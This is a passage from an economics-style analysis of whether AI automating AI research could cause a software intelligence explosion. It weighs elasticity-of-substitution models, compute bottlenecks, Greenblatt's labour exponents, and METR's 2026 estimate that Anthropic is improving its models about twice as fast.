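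A survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that the quality of researchers matters a lot. They asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, slightly above the 5.7 ceiling that is supposed to hold for unlimited labour of any quality. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, the ceiling is too low.

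The ratio of compute to labour in AI research has already risen by orders of magnitude, whereas automating research would lower it. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, as in the slowdown forecast, compute per researcher rises 1,000-fold in about seven and a half years. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at the start, compute's optimal share of the research budget would then be only 6 percent. But compute made up 59 percent of OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute in 2024. Either σ is higher than 0.71, or useful experiments have grown so large that compute has stayed scarce.

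#### Counting experiments instead of chips

Forethought considers the number of experiments more important than the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. On this view, A × K should replace compute, K, in the research function. With m = 1, both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and so does F, whatever the value of σ. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for an explosion becomes λ/β > 1 in every case.

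Sceptics can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. A fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of these, which brings the ceiling back.

Forethought answers first that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. Its second answer is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed.

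This history is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since the number of researchers rose over the same years and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Larger training runs may also have hidden a slowdown by increasing the gains from scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer, and those extra gains would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

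#### Time to adjust

Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that firms short of one input eventually invent production methods that need less of it. Forethought argues that AI researchers who think very quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so σ might be close to 1 almost from the beginning. But they would also need to test new ways of doing research, which uses some of the scarce compute.

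Forethought's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, largely because it judges ceilings below 10 implausible given everything abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every piece of software. Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. It defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 percent.

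In Forethought's range, compute would matter mostly in the later stages. With 100 times the labour, research is 6 to 10 times as fast. With 100,000 times the labour, it could be 20 to 316 times as fast.

### Models without a single elasticity

A CES function represents research as one process with one σ. Forethought suggests that there may be several ways to improve AI, and that a lab would switch to whichever makes the best use of abundant labour.

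Suppose ordinary, compute-heavy research follows the function with ρ = −0.4. An alternative, perhaps theoretical work with tiny models, is initially only a tenth as productive, but its output grows with the square root of labour. The ordinary method remains better until labour has risen about 2,600-fold. With 10,000 times the labour, the ordinary method is 5.3 times as fast as it was at the start, while the alternative is 10 times as fast as the ordinary method was at the start and is still improving. An economist studying today's labs would measure only the σ of the ordinary method, and so would predict a limit on research speed that switching to the alternative would avoid.

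The CES function also treats all labour alike, but a thousand researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate, while one researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast does not. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, however. If a project needs six weeks of work and four weeks of waiting for results, infinitely fast researchers would still take four weeks, a speedup of only 2.5 times. They could work on other projects while they wait, provided there is enough compute to test those too.

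### Greenblatt's exponents

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relies on judgement instead of estimating σ. He explained his reasoning in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after Anthropic appeared to claim a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview. He interprets such a claim as "serial labor acceleration", meaning that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast.

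His formula for the speed of algorithmic progress, which Tadepalli later applied to Anthropic, is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With experiment compute unchanged, the calculation is short:

1. Staff who work four times as fast raise algorithmic progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14.
2. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of overall AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest.
3. Overall progress is therefore (2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76 times as fast.

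Greenblatt rounds these results to 2.15 and 1.75. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires labour to speed up by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3.

He also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table compares all three exponents, along with two CES functions in which labour has a weight of 0.55.

| Research function | Algorithmic progress with staff four times as fast | Overall progress | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
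|---|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |
| Labour exponent 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |
| CES, σ = 0.71 | 1.95 | 1.63 | 7.7 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.47 | No amount is enough |

For a fourfold acceleration, the choice of exponent matters more than the choice between σ = 1 and σ = 0.71. The choice of σ becomes the more important of the two as labour grows by larger factors. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

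Other forecasters' figures imply different exponents. Greenblatt says that in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling overall progress takes roughly an 8-fold acceleration. This implies a labour exponent of 0.44. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. If that means 40-fold, the exponent is only 0.25, which Greenblatt finds very hard to believe.

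Part of this disagreement may be about what "four times as productive" means. An employee who would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI may be doing some of them only because AI makes them quick. Greenblatt guessed that the serial acceleration from Mythos was about 1.55, which by his formula speeds up overall progress by a factor of just under 1.2.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

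METR's November 2026 assessment found a much larger effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

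The public estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

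Unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the trend, could explain the data from public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits METR's chart quite well.

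Anthropic's own figures were similar. In the public version of its August report, it said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

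METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up is much less certain. Bot Mutiny describes it as a guess, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic redacted evidence that an outsider would need to estimate σ, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

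#### How much more productive the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI has accelerated research labour. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If AI has doubled overall progress, algorithms must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before, since training compute accounts for part of the total. If labour and experiment compute have equal exponents, labour must have accelerated by the square of that speedup, or 4-fold to 9-fold.

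Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to around 10-fold. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold.

A σ of 0.71 fits about as well as the Cobb-Douglas function, so that match gives little reason to prefer Cobb-Douglas. With that σ and equal weights, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes 5 to 22 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The speed-up is also uncertain, and its size greatly affects how much labour is needed. By Greenblatt's formula, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires only twice the labour, while a speed-up of 3 requires 12 times as much. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

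Measuring labour directly would remove some of this guesswork. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure the total uplift from AI. Repeating the trial with each new model would show how quickly better AI turns into more research labour, which is the relationship m describes.

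### What the speed-up implies about compute

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result weakens the most pessimistic views about compute, because more labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck. He thinks bottlenecks could still appear later and calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

His caution is justified. If the ceiling were 5.7, algorithms could improve 2.5 times as fast, which is about what METR's estimate requires. After that, unlimited further labour could speed up algorithmic progress by only another factor of 2.3.

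Davidson's inference also depends on where the extra research effort came from. If Anthropic bought much more experiment compute when its researchers became more productive, the episode doesn't show what labour can do on its own. Tadepalli argues that this probably happened, which is why he attributes only 44 percent of the acceleration directly to AI. He attributes another 36 percent to research compute and leaves 20 percent unexplained.

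The split depends on how far Anthropic increased its compute. If it added κ percent more research compute for every 1 percent rise in effective labour, then with Greenblatt's exponents,

labour's share of the combined gain = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45κ)

Tadepalli assumes that κ is 1, which gives 55 percent. For labour to account for 80 percent of the combined gain, κ would have to be about 0.3. Barlark's summary of his essay covers three ways in which labour's share could be that high:

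- *Expensive compute.* Each doubling of research compute would have to raise the cost of an additional unit about 2.5-fold.
- *Slow adjustment.* Anthropic would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because labs constantly reconsider how they divide their compute.
- *A higher exponent on labour.* Labour would need an exponent of about 0.9. Labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests an exponent below 0.55 if spending reflects what each input contributes.

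Expensive compute is the most plausible of these, given the chip shortages AI companies report. But if labour and compute are complements, labs have more reason to pay for extra compute, and labour's share stays below 75 percent even if the cost of compute rises fourfold with each doubling.

Public data aren't enough to determine how much research compute Anthropic added. Its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, but fast growth in compute already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so research compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Anthropic could probably have afforded this, since its revenue has been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3-fold to 4-fold for OpenAI, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

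Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Regular compute figures that separated experiments from final training runs would allow a proper test of Tadepalli's argument.

With a fixed stock of chips, the feedback loop from AI doing AI research would be stronger the more easily labour can replace compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that governments could slow AI by restricting research compute.

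### Late adoption of reinforcement learning

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from a productive new method, reinforcement learning, rather than from more labour or compute. Davidson thinks reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. If Anthropic also scaled up this kind of training later than OpenAI did, much of the gain would fall after October 2025. METR's comparison would then overstate how much AI had sped up the research.

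The lower estimate for all developers, 1.4, is consistent with this explanation. METR also lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its result could be too high, but Anthropic's historical rate doesn't look slow. dprkay gives the recent trend as 29 index points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier trend of about 15. Epoch AI found almost the same rate, 15.5 points a year, for the leading models of all developers after April 2024. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses its own version of the index.

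Late adoption probably explains some of the speed-up in late 2025, and METR itself suspects other factors were at work then. It is a weaker explanation for progress that is still fast a year later, unless returns to reinforcement learning have stayed unusually high.

Davidson treats the gain from reinforcement learning as a sign that research effort has higher returns than he thought, but this may overstate those returns. In the research function, one unusually productive method looks like a temporary rise in the constant θ, which speeds up progress while it lasts. An explosion depends instead on m, σ and λ/β, which a single method doesn't necessarily change.

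### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

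The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements can be true if AI has become important to the work but has not yet changed the overall pace much. More frequent releases would not by themselves show faster progress, because a lab can release smaller improvements more often.

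A steady index also doesn't show that compute is the bottleneck. If AI made Google DeepMind's researchers 1.3 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would predict only a 10 percent rise in the overall pace, which would be easy to miss in a noisy index. If AI made them five times as productive and the index still didn't accelerate, that would be strong evidence for a low σ. Google DeepMind would need to publish both its research compute and a measure of its researchers' productivity before anyone could tell these cases apart.
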